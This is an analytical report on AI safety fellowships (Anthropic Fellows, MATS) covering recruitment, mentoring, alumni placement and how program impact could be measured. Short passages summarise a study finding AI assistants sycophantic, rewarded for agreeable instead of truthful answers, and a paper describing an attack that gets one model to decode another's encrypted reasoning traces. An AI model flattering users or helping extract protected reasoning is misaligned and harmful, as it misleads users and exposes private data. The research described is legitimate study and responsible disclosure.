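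Anthropic changed its description of the program to match. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, the stated purpose was to accelerate AI safety research and develop research talent. The newer posting refers to "AI research and engineering talent", a phrase the University of Chicago repeats in its listing for graduate students. Future counts of fellows could therefore include people who never worked on safety, unless Anthropic reports each track separately.

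Still, the fellowship has done a good deal for people outside Anthropic. Anyone can use the code for subliminal learning and circuit tracing, and academics have used the subliminal learning code to challenge the fellows' conclusions. More than 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic. The rest could still be a majority, and some of them work on safety elsewhere. Anthropic writes that it has supported "many more fellows" in doing such work. If this means that more fellows went into safety work elsewhere than joined Anthropic, over 70% of past fellows would be working on safety. If it only means "many others", the share could be much smaller. Anthropic gives no figure for fellows at universities.

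Universities lose little when the program hires mid-career engineers, the people the pilot was meant for. But the fellows may be getting younger. USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, recommended the program to recent and soon-to-be graduates, particularly those finishing in December. Some of them might otherwise have started a PhD.

Anthropic has also begun to recruit people further along in academic careers. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting is for people who have, or are about to complete, a PhD in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. The fellowship pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. Fellows test and improve how well Claude reasons in their fields, and can use Anthropic's internal evaluation tools. This work is again partly capabilities research.

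In late 2026, Anthropic opened a residency for professors, company founders and senior engineers, modeled on the fellowship. It lasts from six weeks to six months and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. A professor could fit the shortest placement into a summer and then return to teaching, but Anthropic is looking for people who want to move into full-time work on AI. Most of its permanent research jobs require living in San Francisco.

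## Lab staff as mentors in MATS

Anthropic runs its own fellowship and can hire anyone who does well in it. A nonprofit runs MATS, but the mentors choose their own fellows, so a lab employee who mentors there can still use the program to get to know possible colleagues.

The pilot in late 2021 had about five participants, who came from an introductory course on AI safety. One of them, Ryan Kidd, is now co-executive director. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the largest program so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

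### How mentors choose their fellows

In a 2026 online discussion, Kidd wrote that "mentors, not fellows, are MATS' main client". Mentors volunteer their time, and Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. The best mentors want to work only with the best applicants, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else.

MATS picks the mentors first. Kidd described the process in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organizations rates the mentor applicants. MATS then adds some mentors for variety, because it suspects the committee has biases.

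About 2,200 people applied to be fellows in summer 2026, according to MATS. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and graded the rest. For the track that involves running experiments, the grade was

Score = 0.50 · R + 0.35 · T + 0.15 · S

R stands for research skills, T for technical ability and S for soft skills. T was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS multiplied R by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the projects they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in a neighboring area and by 0.6 if it was further away. Someone with perfect marks from a distant field could therefore get only 80% of the maximum score.

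The top 600 or so then applied to particular mentors or teams, who ranked their own applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers. In earlier rounds, each mentor or team reviewed its own applications from the start. The new system saves mentors a lot of time, but they may never see an unusual candidate they would have liked.

Some mentors also set their own tests. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and report what they find. For the winter 2023–24 program, Nanda trained 30 people for several weeks, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and then chose ten to supervise, nearly a sixth of the 63 MATS fellows that winter.

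Ethan Perez, who moved to Anthropic after doing research at DeepMind, influenced MATS's selection more widely. At his suggestion, MATS hired a company to give some applicants a programming test that winter. Of the people MATS accepted, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. Anthropic later gave programming tests a large role in choosing its own fellows.

MATS does not seem to have published what share of its mentors work at labs. The mentors Kidd named in January 2026 include Perez, Samuel Marks and Kyle Fish at Anthropic, and Nanda, Erik Jenner, David Lindner and Victoria Krakovna at Google DeepMind. The closest available figure comes from ratings Kidd reported, which imply that about a third of fellows in winter 2023–24 had a mentor at a lab. The share may have changed a good deal since then. Anthropic's Alignment Science team now takes fellows as a group, but so do the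 UK government's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as Redwood Research.

### From a 12-week project to a job

Mentors give up research time to take part. In winter 2023–24, fellows said their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and 95% of mentors said taking one more fellow would have cut into their own projects. In return, mentors get help with their research and practice at supervising. But fewer mentors than expected found that the program had advanced their research agenda. MATS attributed this to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than could be achieved in ten weeks.

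Lab mentors can also use MATS to look for people to hire. Kidd wrote in 2024 that MATS let senior members of safety teams hire people they had worked with for up to six and a half months, after seeing how capable they were and how much they cared about safety. A fellow who does the 12-week program and the longest extension now spends nearly 15 months in MATS, compared with four in Anthropic's fellowship. The hiring managers Teichman interviewed trusted direct experience of working with a candidate more than anything else.

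Many fellows need the extension to finish their work. MATS reports that fellows in the 2024 extension, which then lasted four months, felt they had only begun to build momentum in the main program. About 75% of them later published something, such as a paper, a blog post or code. In January 2026 Kidd said about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, and by September MATS reported an acceptance rate of over 80%.

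In 2024, fellows needed outside funding, a good research plan and their mentor's endorsement to get into the extension. The endorsement requirement gave mentors a lot of influence over fellows' careers. MATS acknowledged that fellows may hide problems from mentors who will be evaluating them, which was one of its reasons for giving fellows research managers.

MATS tried out research management with Perez's fellows in autumn 2023. Before then, fellows could book optional sessions on planning and productivity with staff who rarely spoke to the mentors. In the pilot, one person met all of Perez's fellows every week, asked about their research and sent Perez a written report on their progress and problems. The pilot went so well that MATS extended the system to other mentors. The median fellow in the winter program estimated that it helped them get 10% more done. Of the mentors who answered,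 57% said they would probably not have found the time to give the same support themselves.

This makes it practical for a lab employee with a full-time job to supervise several people. It also gives the mentor a more complete picture of each fellow. That could help fellows when they do well, but it may make it harder for them to confide in the research manager. MATS planned to pass on information only with the fellow's consent, and one manager said fellows used to edit the reports before Perez saw them.

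The extension offered other ways to meet lab staff. In 2024, MATS took fellows to Google DeepMind's London offices, where they pitched their projects to its safety researchers and discussed them. In a 2025 MATS survey of alumni, 21 of the 123 respondents said a reference from their mentor had helped them. More mentioned better skills (32), a stronger résumé (30) or professional connections (24).

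MATS is easier than Anthropic's fellowship to enter from abroad. It accepts people of all nationalities, and it wrote at the start of 2026 that about half its fellows are international. Anthropic requires permission to work in one of three countries. MATS pays much less. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, while Anthropic's $3,850 a week comes to nearly $17,000 a month. The computing budgets are similar, at up to $16,000 a month for technical fellows at MATS and about $15,000 at Anthropic.

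### What fellows work on with lab staff

Lab mentors can bring in resources that MATS doesn't have. Dan Valentine, a former fellow who now works at Anthropic, recalls that Perez got his group access to more models and a large computing budget, and introduced them to people who became collaborators.

Another fellow, Meg Tong, worked with Perez and others on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, even when it's wrong. The researchers found that five leading AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. In the human judgments that companies use to train such assistants, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

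This is a practical example of how an assistant can earn high rewards by being agreeable instead of truthful, a weakness in reward modeling that David Krueger later studied at Cambridge. Two of Tong's co-authors, Kamal Ndousse and Sam McCandlish, had come through OpenAI's early training programs.

MATS fellows can also study the products of the companies that supply mentors. In August 2026, Alexander Panfilov, Joachim Schaeffer and colleagues published *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. Leading companies encrypt the reasoning their models write before answering and send it to the customer, whose software returns it with the next message. The researchers found that a provider's models accepted one another's encrypted text. They could give a stronger model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker, less protected model and get the weaker model to write it out.

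They showed this with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning that developers had unknowingly shared in public code repositories, and recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials from them. They disclosed the problem responsibly and proposed fixes. An employee at one of the three companies might have had more trouble publishing such a paper, whether the flaw was in their employer's product or a competitor's.

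### The 2024 dispute over recruitment

Before the career fair in the winter 2023–24 program, 23 fellows told MATS which organizations they most wanted to see there. The top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash Wasil, who worked on AI policy, called the ranking "somewhat striking" after MATS published it. He suspected that most fellows could do more good at a government AI safety institute, at METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) or by starting something new.

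Kidd replied that the fellows' preferences followed from their research. That winter, 44% of them were working on interpretability and 17% on oversight or on controlling models that might be misaligned. Labs had some of the best teams in these areas. Fellows liked the idea of working for a government institute or an evaluation group, but wanted to continue their current research. New organizations also had trouble raising money. Kidd added that the fellows had been asked which employers to invite, so their answers showed little about how many of them wanted to start their own organizations.

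Wasil thought the influence probably ran both ways, since people might also choose interpretability because they wanted to work at a lab. MATS selected the mentors and the fellows, so it was partly responsible for what they wanted. Another fellowship, ERA, planned to have two-thirds of its fellows work on governance. Labs were already popular and could pay far more than governments, so they needed less help with hiring. Wasil asked whether the best use of a training program was really "serving as an upskilling program for the scaling labs", meaning the companies that train the largest models.

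Nanda, who acknowledged bias as a Google DeepMind employee, defended the fellows' choices. Nanda argued that whoever builds the most advanced AI will need an excellent alignment team, that some alignment research requires direct access to the newest models, and that labs are good places for people early in their careers to learn engineering. Nanda agreed that it would be bad if fellows joined capabilities teams, and saw good arguments for doing evaluations either inside or outside labs. Nanda was skeptical of inexperienced researchers starting organizations.

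Kidd also wanted lab safety teams to be larger and to have more experienced people who cared about reducing risk. To show that most fellows did care, Kidd cited mentors' ratings of their "value alignment", meaning a fellow's commitment to reducing the risks of AI. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant someone was partly motivated by this aim but might switch if it became too inconvenient.

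Another commenter objected that many of these mentors worked at labs or closely with them, and so would be poor judges of whether people joined labs for money or status. Kidd replied that lab mentors gave their fellows an average rating of 7.3, compared with 8.0 from other mentors. Among fellows who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of those who scored higher.

Kidd's two possible explanations were that lab mentors were stricter and that they had more fellows with weak commitment. Kidd thought both were probably true, while the critic thought the second was much more likely. The ratings can't separate these explanations, because mentors rated only their own fellows. Mentors also evaluated only 56 people, so 63% of the low scorers was probably about five fellows. A better test would have the same people, some from labs and some from elsewhere, rate every fellow without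 knowing who had supervised them.

If the critic was right, the fellows most likely to impress a lab employee were also somewhat less committed to safety. Kidd acknowledged the related risk that well-meaning young researchers might lose their commitment at a lab or find it hard to raise concerns there. Kidd planned a workshop on safety culture in labs, and reported that only 3.7% of surveyed alumni worked on capabilities.

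Wasil pointed out that much of this reply gave reasons to think helping lab safety teams was worthwhile, when the question was whether something else would be better. Kidd answered that MATS couldn't find enough governance mentors. It had contacted 25 people for the next two programs, and seven more had expressed interest. The argument was mostly about labs, governments and nonprofits, though Nanda mentioned academic groups as one of the main alternatives for interpretability research.

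### Where alumni went

Thirty-six of the fellows from that winter took part in the extension. About five months after it ended, 18 answered follow-up questions from MATS.

| Situation in December 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
| PhD | 4 |
| Established organizations | 3 |
| No job yet | 3 |
| Building skills in industry, outside safety | 1 |
| Co-founding a safety organization | 1 |

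MATS gives two figures for established organizations, 6% and about 17%. The table uses the higher one, which brings the total to 18.

Most of this group had wanted to join a lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and succeeded. One person took a technical job at a lab, but not in safety. More of the group went to universities than to labs. Wasil was right that labs attracted these fellows, but in 2024 few of them went from MATS to labs.

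This is still the clearest published breakdown by type of work, but it covers few people and leaves out anyone who got a job straight after the main program and so didn't need an extension. Before the extension, mentors had judged that 23 of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get an offer from a lab safety team within a year if they wanted one. The mentors may have been too optimistic, or some of the 23 may have found jobs without appearing in the follow-up. Five months was also too soon to see where everyone would end up. Sara Price, whom MATS quotes on the value of the extension, later joined Anthropic.

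MATS has published broader figures several times in 2026, but they don't separate labs from other employers. The June figures come from MATS (2026).

| Date | Participants so far | Papers | Alumni in safety work | Alumni covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 446 | More than 150 | About 80% | All alumni, as worded |
| June 2026 | More than 500 | More than 200 | 80% | Those who finished before 2025 |
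| September 2026 | 631 | More than 220 | 75% | All alumni, as worded |

The fall from 80% to 75% may not mean that fellows are doing worse. The June figure leaves out recent graduates, many of whom may still be in the extension or looking for work. MATS used the same cutoff in 2025, so the early 2026 figure may leave them out too. On the other hand, MATS has been growing quickly, and the number of junior jobs may not have kept pace. Kidd uses "safety work" broadly. In January, Kidd first spoke of permanent jobs, then explained that some of the 80% were independent researchers living on grants.

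In 2025, MATS reported more than 200 alumni across employers that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and several nonprofits. That total doesn't show how many were at labs. By September 2026, the MATS website named 28 employers: four labs, one government institute, four university groups, and 19 nonprofits, funders and smaller companies. The list shows how widely alumni have spread, but not how many each employer hired.

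In an earlier survey, MATS received 72 replies in 2024 from alumni of its first four programs. About half had jobs or internships in alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4% worked on capabilities. MATS also listed three alumni who chose capabilities, two of whom had replied too late for the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, though one of them described the job as "alignment and pretraining". The numbers are tiny, but they show that a safety program can also lead to a lab's core work.

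Some fellows mentored by lab staff go on to work outside the labs. Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored, leads the model transparency team at the AI Security Institute. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored Marius Hobbhahn, who became chief executive of Apollo Research, and Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus. Both organizations study AI safety. Hobbhahn said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because its founders got to know one another's work there before they had to commit to anything.

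Another of Hubinger's fellows, Nina Panickssery, did go to Anthropic. Her MATS paper, on steering a Llama model by changing its internal activity, won an award at a major language processing conference in 2024. She has since mentored MATS fellows, as have Hobbhahn and Hoogland. As in OpenAI's early programs, some former participants now teach later ones, but MATS's do so while working at labs and nonprofits.

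### Fellows who had a university to return to

In winter 2023–24, 48% of MATS fellows were studying for a bachelor's, master's or PhD. Kidd has advised many people interested in the field to stay in academia and finish a bachelor's degree or a PhD, since those with more research experience do much better at MATS.

The four university groups on MATS's list of employers are Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Alignment Research Group at New York University, the Bau group at Northeastern University, and Mila in Montreal. The New York group also provided mentors in winter 2023–24. Fellows can therefore enter university research through MATS without working with an AI lab.

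Several people who answered the 2024 survey had brought research from MATS to their universities. One, at Imperial College London, was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. Another, in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, was continuing research begun at MATS. A third had interested other people at their university in alignment, and their adviser was about to offer a course on AI safety, which could introduce many students to the subject, including some who would never apply to MATS.

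One doctoral student said MATS had slightly strained their relationship with their supervisor, because they had gone away to work on something unrelated to the PhD. Another former fellow was a postdoc working on other subjects and could only think about alignment research in their spare time. Both stayed at their universities, at least for a time, but they seem to have done little safety research as part of their main jobs there.

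Another respondent was about to pause a PhD "for the foreseeable future" to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic. The team would study "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give harmful tendencies to learn how such tendencies arise. The respondent expected to do useful alignment research there, gain experience with the newest models and build up savings. A doctoral program could more easily offer useful research than experience with the newest models or the chance to save money.

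Johannes Treutlein's career included both outcomes. In summer 2022, Treutlein joined MATS under Hubinger, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They wrote a paper on the risks of using AI models to make predictions, and Treutlein followed it with a paper on how to reward such models for honest predictions. Treutlein then started a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A 2023 follow-up on MATS participants would have counted this as a success for universities.

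By 2024, Treutlein was working at Anthropic, where Hubinger had also moved. Treutlein's job is to stress-test the company's alignment work. Treutlein credits MATS with pairing the two and says it would otherwise have been harder to get involved in Hubinger's projects. It isn't clear whether that connection led to the job, but the case shows that a mentor at a nonprofit can become a link to a lab by taking a job there.

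MATS seems to focus more on preparing people for other employers than for universities. Teichman's interviews were meant to help programs prepare candidates for jobs. MATS chose interviewees from funders, think tanks, labs, government and safety organizations, but didn't list universities as a category. Professors might have asked for different skills, such as teaching or planning several years of research.

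### How the program has changed since 2024

Research at MATS has become more varied. In the program running in January 2026, evaluations accounted for 27% and interpretability for 26%, whereas interpretability had accounted for 44% two years earlier. This partly answers Wasil, because governments and nonprofits do a lot of evaluation work. Governance still made up only about 10%, a share that Kidd said had barely changed in two years. The committee that rates mentors had given governance researchers relatively low scores, even though many of its members work in that field. Kidd suggested that governance research may be harder to do well, and noted that other programs specialize in it.

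For autumn 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to start organizations and another on biological risks. The first could help with a problem Kidd raised in 2024, that good founders are hard to attract and train. Kidd has also said MATS was considering a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers.

Labs have been hiring more quickly. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, was doubling. The fellows who found no lab jobs in 2024 might have done better in 2026. But hiring managers told MATS that they had money and open positions and struggled to find people who could soon lead research or manage others.

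The labs also pay more than most of their competitors. Kidd estimated that a junior software engineer at a lab could earn about $350,000 a year, while a research scientist at FAR.AI might earn $100,000 to $170,000. METR tries to keep up by paying more than $300,000 for most jobs. PhD students earn far less than any of these. Because of this gap, a lab offer may be enough to make a doctoral student reconsider going back to their PhD, even if their lab mentor didn't try to recruit them.

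## What the outcome figures can show

Anthropic has hired over 35% of its past fellows, and MATS reports that 75% of its alumni work in safety. These placement rates show where people were at a particular time. Judging what a program achieved also requires knowing whether its participants would have got those jobs without it, and whether their employers would otherwise have found someone just as good.

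Suppose an engineer finishes a fellowship and joins a lab's safety team. If the lab would have hired the engineer anyway, the program at most sped up the hire. If the lab would otherwise have hired an equally good runner-up, the program changed who got the job but didn't make the team stronger. The placement rate is the same in both cases.

### An audit of 17 programs

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, examined how 17 training programs measure their results. The programs included MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and Constellation's Astra fellowship. She used AI to search for published figures, then checked each one against the live page.

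| What the program had published | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with rejected applicants or any similar group | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its figures | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

This means outsiders can't tell how well the programs work, but it doesn't show that the programs fail. Thomas-Walters acknowledged that most are small and short, and that few have staff trained in evaluation. Some evidence is also private. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without sharing the results.

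The programs with the most money tended to publish the fewest details. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has raised $35 million. It reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define these roles or explain how it counted them. AI Safety Camp, which spends at most $300,000 a year, was the only program that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd suspected that it did this because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had less reason to.

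The audit soon prompted ML4Good, a training program that wasn't among the 17, to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good gave its response rate and tried to estimate the outcomes of people who hadn't replied. It had no comparison group but planned to add one for its next cohort.

### People who don't reply

MATS is one of the few programs to publish a response rate, so readers can work out how far off its figures could be. The 72 alumni who answered the 2024 survey were 46% of those from the first four programs, so about 85 of roughly 157 alumni didn't reply. Among those who did, 56 (78%) were doing alignment work, either in a job or internship or independently.

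The true share doing alignment work was between 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 people who didn't reply were doing it, and 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in alignment, the share would be about 57%. Someone who has left the field has less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true figure was probably below the 78% found among respondents, but the survey can't show how far below.

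A few late replies can change such figures a lot. The 1.4% of respondents who worked on capabilities was one person, and two more gave the same answer too late to be included in the statistics. MATS first listed five people in capabilities work, but removed two who hadn't finished the program before winter 2023–24. One of the remaining three was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety, so people who chose the same answer could mean different things by it.

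MATS's 2025 survey had 123 respondents. If MATS invited all of the roughly 446 people who had taken part in the program by the start of 2026, about 28% replied, and the possible range would be even wider. MATS describes the survey as skewed toward engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound.

That analysis also appears to break respondents down by employer, but the numbers are hard to believe. It lists 100% of one group of 18 respondents at frontier labs and 94% at AI safety organizations. Across all the groups listed, the percentages imply that about 81% of respondents were at frontier labs. A job on a lab's safety team could count under both headings, but when MATS followed up with its 2024 extension fellows, it found very few at labs. The categories may be wrongly coded, so the 81% is not a reliable estimate of how many MATS alumni join labs.

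Programs can avoid the problem of missing replies by looking people up. BlueDot Impact did this for its 2022 alignment course, using participants' applications and online profiles. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that 18 of the 342 people accepted, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. Most placement rates don't include a count of people already in the field. Even with that count, readers can't tell how many of the others would have moved into safety without the course, since people who sign up are already interested.

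### Clay's dataset

For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay used online profiles to study 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, several governance programs and Tarbell, a program for journalists. About 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. When a reader asked about labs, Clay roughly estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

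That is the closest available figure for how many fellows from a range of programs end up in non-safety work at labs, but it is weak. Clay worked quickly, with help from AI tools, and judged by eye whether each job counted as safety work. The dataset also includes some people who were still in their fellowships.

The figure of 80% working in safety covers only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay thought was between a third and a half of them. If it was half, the share of all alumni in safety work could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If it was a third, the range is 27% to 93%. A reader suggested that people who had left AI might not bother to list a fellowship, which would make the 80% too high, but that some senior safety researchers might not list it either.

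The date of the post matters because the field has grown fast. Thomas-Walters dates it to January 2024, which can't be right, because Clay found 218 people from MATS and only about 157 had finished the program by the end of 2023. The post probably dates from around the start of 2026, since a reader compared Clay's number with the 446 alumni MATS was reporting then.

The 80% figure is not much help in choosing between universities and labs, because it combines nonprofits, universities, governments and the labs' own safety teams. Clay's 4.5% leaves out the safety teams, where most people who come through these programs hope to work if they join a lab.

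The dataset is more useful for showing how much the programs overlap. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. If someone does two and then gets a safety job, both programs can count that job in their placement rates, so adding up the programs' figures would exaggerate the number of people who have entered the field.

### What alumni think would have happened

MATS has tried to measure its effect by asking its alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. (The share working in alignment was also 78%.) Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78% is presumably a share of those who had, or about 38 people. The most common publications were LessWrong posts.

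MATS doesn't report how many people answered "possibly" and how many answered "probably", although the two answers are very different. Other answers suggest more modest effects. 10% of alumni said MATS brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said it did so by one to six months. Only 8% thought the program had made their work much better.

The founders of new organizations also differed in how much they credited MATS. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought it probably wouldn't have existed in any form without MATS. The founder of Timaeus expected that something like its research agenda would have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Founders know their own plans better than any evaluator does, but they can't know whom they would have met or what they would have done without the program, and those who are grateful to it may give it too much credit.

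A few alumni reported harm. One, a former machine learning engineer, might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another came away feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, and their involvement slowed. People with experiences like these may be less likely to fill in a survey.

Thomas-Walters thought the most important result was that 30% of respondents would have joined MATS without a stipend. She thought people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid were the most likely to have entered the field anyway. If so, the results MATS reports as the effect of the program may reflect its skill at choosing people.

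This worry is reasonable, but the 30% figure doesn't show whether it is correct. A person might offer to work for nothing because they are determined to enter the field by any route, or because MATS gives them a mentor they couldn't find elsewhere. In the second case, the program would make a large difference to them. The question also provides no information about the other 70%, who needed some money to take part.

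### Kidd's reply

Kidd responded that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to find people who would never have entered the field otherwise. It picks the strongest applicants it can. Kidd argued that these applicants would presumably take a better option, such as a permanent safety job, if they had one, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious.

That argument shows that fellows lacked a better offer when they joined, but some might have had one six months later. If a program aims to get people into the field sooner, its placement rate is the wrong measure. A program that got everyone in a year early could have the same placement rate after three years as one that made no difference. Thomas-Walters suggested measuring how long people take to get their first safety job, which can be compared with the time rejected applicants take.

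Another reader proposed that MATS pick at random from among its best applicants for one round, then follow both those admitted and those turned away. Kidd thought the drawbacks were too great, partly because mentors would no longer choose their fellows. Kidd expects very capable AI within a few years, so giving the best mentors slightly weaker fellows for even one round could do real harm. The most valuable results, such as new organizations and senior jobs, also tend to take 6 to 18 months to appear.

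Thomas-Walters had proposed studying people who have already applied, which would avoid these serious objections to an experiment. The study would not change who gets in or require any work from the mentors, and no one would have to wait for outcomes, because enough time has passed since the earlier cohorts to see where people ended up.

### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

She proposes a regression discontinuity design. Many programs score applicants and admit those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it should be much alike, so if their careers then diverge sharply, the program is a likely cause.

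In an invented example, a program scores its applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Eighteen months after the decision, researchers look up 240 applicants who scored near the cutoff.

| Score | Admitted? | People | In safety work after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | No | 60 | 27 (45%) |
| 65–69 | No | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| 70–74 | Yes | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| 75–79 | Yes | 60 | 45 (75%) |

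The program could advertise a placement rate of 72.5%, since 87 of the 120 people it admitted are in safety work. But 47.5% of the rejected applicants are too, so the difference is 25 percentage points. Part of that difference has nothing to do with the program. On each side of the cutoff, people with higher scores do better, by 5 points per row. To separate this trend from the effect of admission, researchers can fit the equation

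Y = α + τD + β(X − c) + γD(X − c) + ε

Y is 1 if the person works in safety and 0 if not, X is their score, and c is the cutoff. D is 1 if the program admitted them and 0 if it didn't. α is the expected outcome for a rejected applicant right at the cutoff, β is how quickly outcomes improve with the score among rejected applicants, γ allows that rate to differ among admitted applicants, and ε covers everything else. τ is the effect of admission, measured as the jump in outcomes at the cutoff. In the example it is 15 percentage points, much less than the 72.5% in the advertisement.

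The method works only if people close to the cutoff are similar, and there is some evidence that they are. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the program. It describes fine distinctions among the strongest applicants as "largely guesswork". The analysis could include only people who got in, and applications may be better at separating them from the much weaker applicants who didn't, but a comparison near the cutoff depends on the strong applicants.

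MATS doesn't have a single admissions cutoff, so researchers would have to compare applicants just above and just below each mentor's or team's cutoff. The about 63 people on the waiting list for the summer 2026 program (MATS, 2026) are a natural group to follow.

Some people who narrowly miss a place will get into another fellowship, or into the same one on their next try. The comparison then measures how much better it is to get into this program now than to take the next best option. For a funder deciding whether to expand MATS, that may be the more useful measure, but it would understate what fellowships achieve as a whole.

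### Small cohorts and exceptional people

Most programs are too small to study this way on their own. LASR Labs, for instance, takes only 12 to 16 people at a time. In the invented example, the margin of error on the 15-point effect is about 27 points in either direction, so the program might have had a large effect or none. Cutting the margin to 9 points would take nine times as many people, or 2,160. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programs to pool their data, even though this makes it harder to judge any one of them.

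If pooling is impossible, she would simply compare people who just got in with those who just missed out. In the example, that means comparing 70% with 50%. The margin of error falls to about 17 points, but the 20-point difference now includes 5 points that the higher-scoring group would probably have gained anyway.

An inconclusive result could also do damage. A staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs a fund that supports such projects, pointed out that people might read it as proof that a program doesn't work. Researchers would need to work out beforehand the smallest effect they could detect, and whether the program would be worth its cost if the effect were smaller than that.

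The hardest objection to comparing applicants near the admissions cutoff is that it would leave out the few people who matter most, because they were always going to get in. Someone who works with ML4Good said its courses exist mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined.

Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make its biggest difference to people near the cutoff. That seems right for getting a job, but it is less convincing for starting an organization. Marius Hobbhahn could probably have found safety work without MATS, but might never have founded Apollo Research.

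Programs may also be worse at spotting exceptional people than they think. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who reviewed early impressions of 60 junior safety researchers. The two who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If that is common, some future leaders are near the cutoff after all, though a study would need a very large sample to detect their influence.

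The practical obstacles are smaller. Programs collected application scores to choose participants, so they would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the scores in research. Programs could also be tempted to publish only flattering results. Thomas-Walters recommended that they announce their outcome measures and planned analysis in advance, and that whoever classifies applicants' jobs not know who got in.

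### What near-miss studies have found elsewhere

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used this method in *The Matthew effect in science funding* to study a Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates. Of those who narrowly won one, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly lost. Ten to 16 years after the competition, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, against 19% of the narrow losers.

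The grant winners had more successful careers, but the grant didn't measurably increase their publications or citations. A fellowship could likewise help people get jobs without making them better researchers, so placement rates aren't a reliable measure of research quality.

Rejection itself seems to have discouraged some applicants from trying again. Only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners, and Bol and colleagues found that this wasn't because the losers had left academia or moved abroad. In a study of safety fellowships, part of any gap between fellows and rejected applicants might similarly come from the rejected applicants giving up. MATS turns away the great majority of its applicants, so this could be a significant drawback of such a selective program.

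The Research on Research Institute later tested the idea with more than 100,000 applications to 14 programs in four countries. It found that early success again led to more funding later, mainly because winners applied more often (*Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*). Overall, 26% of early winners got later funding, compared with 15% of other applicants. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the apparent benefit of winning came from differences between the applicants. If fellowships are similar, comparing fellows with all rejected applicants would greatly exaggerate the programs' effect.

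*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) comes closer to the structure of a fellowship, because it looked at mentoring as well as money. It examined Start-Up Chile, a government program that gave new companies about $40,000 and shared office space for six months. The program accepted 616 of its 3,258 applicants in the period studied. Among applicants near the acceptance cutoff, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that the money and office space helped companies raise funds, grow or survive.

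Some participants also competed for extra training, which included monthly meetings with staff, peers and industry experts, and introductions to useful people. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee compared the 59 companies that got it with 217 that competed and didn't. For companies near the cutoff, the training and basic support together raised the chance of getting further investment by 21% and roughly doubled the number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8. The researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of what the companies learned from the effect of the prestige of being chosen.

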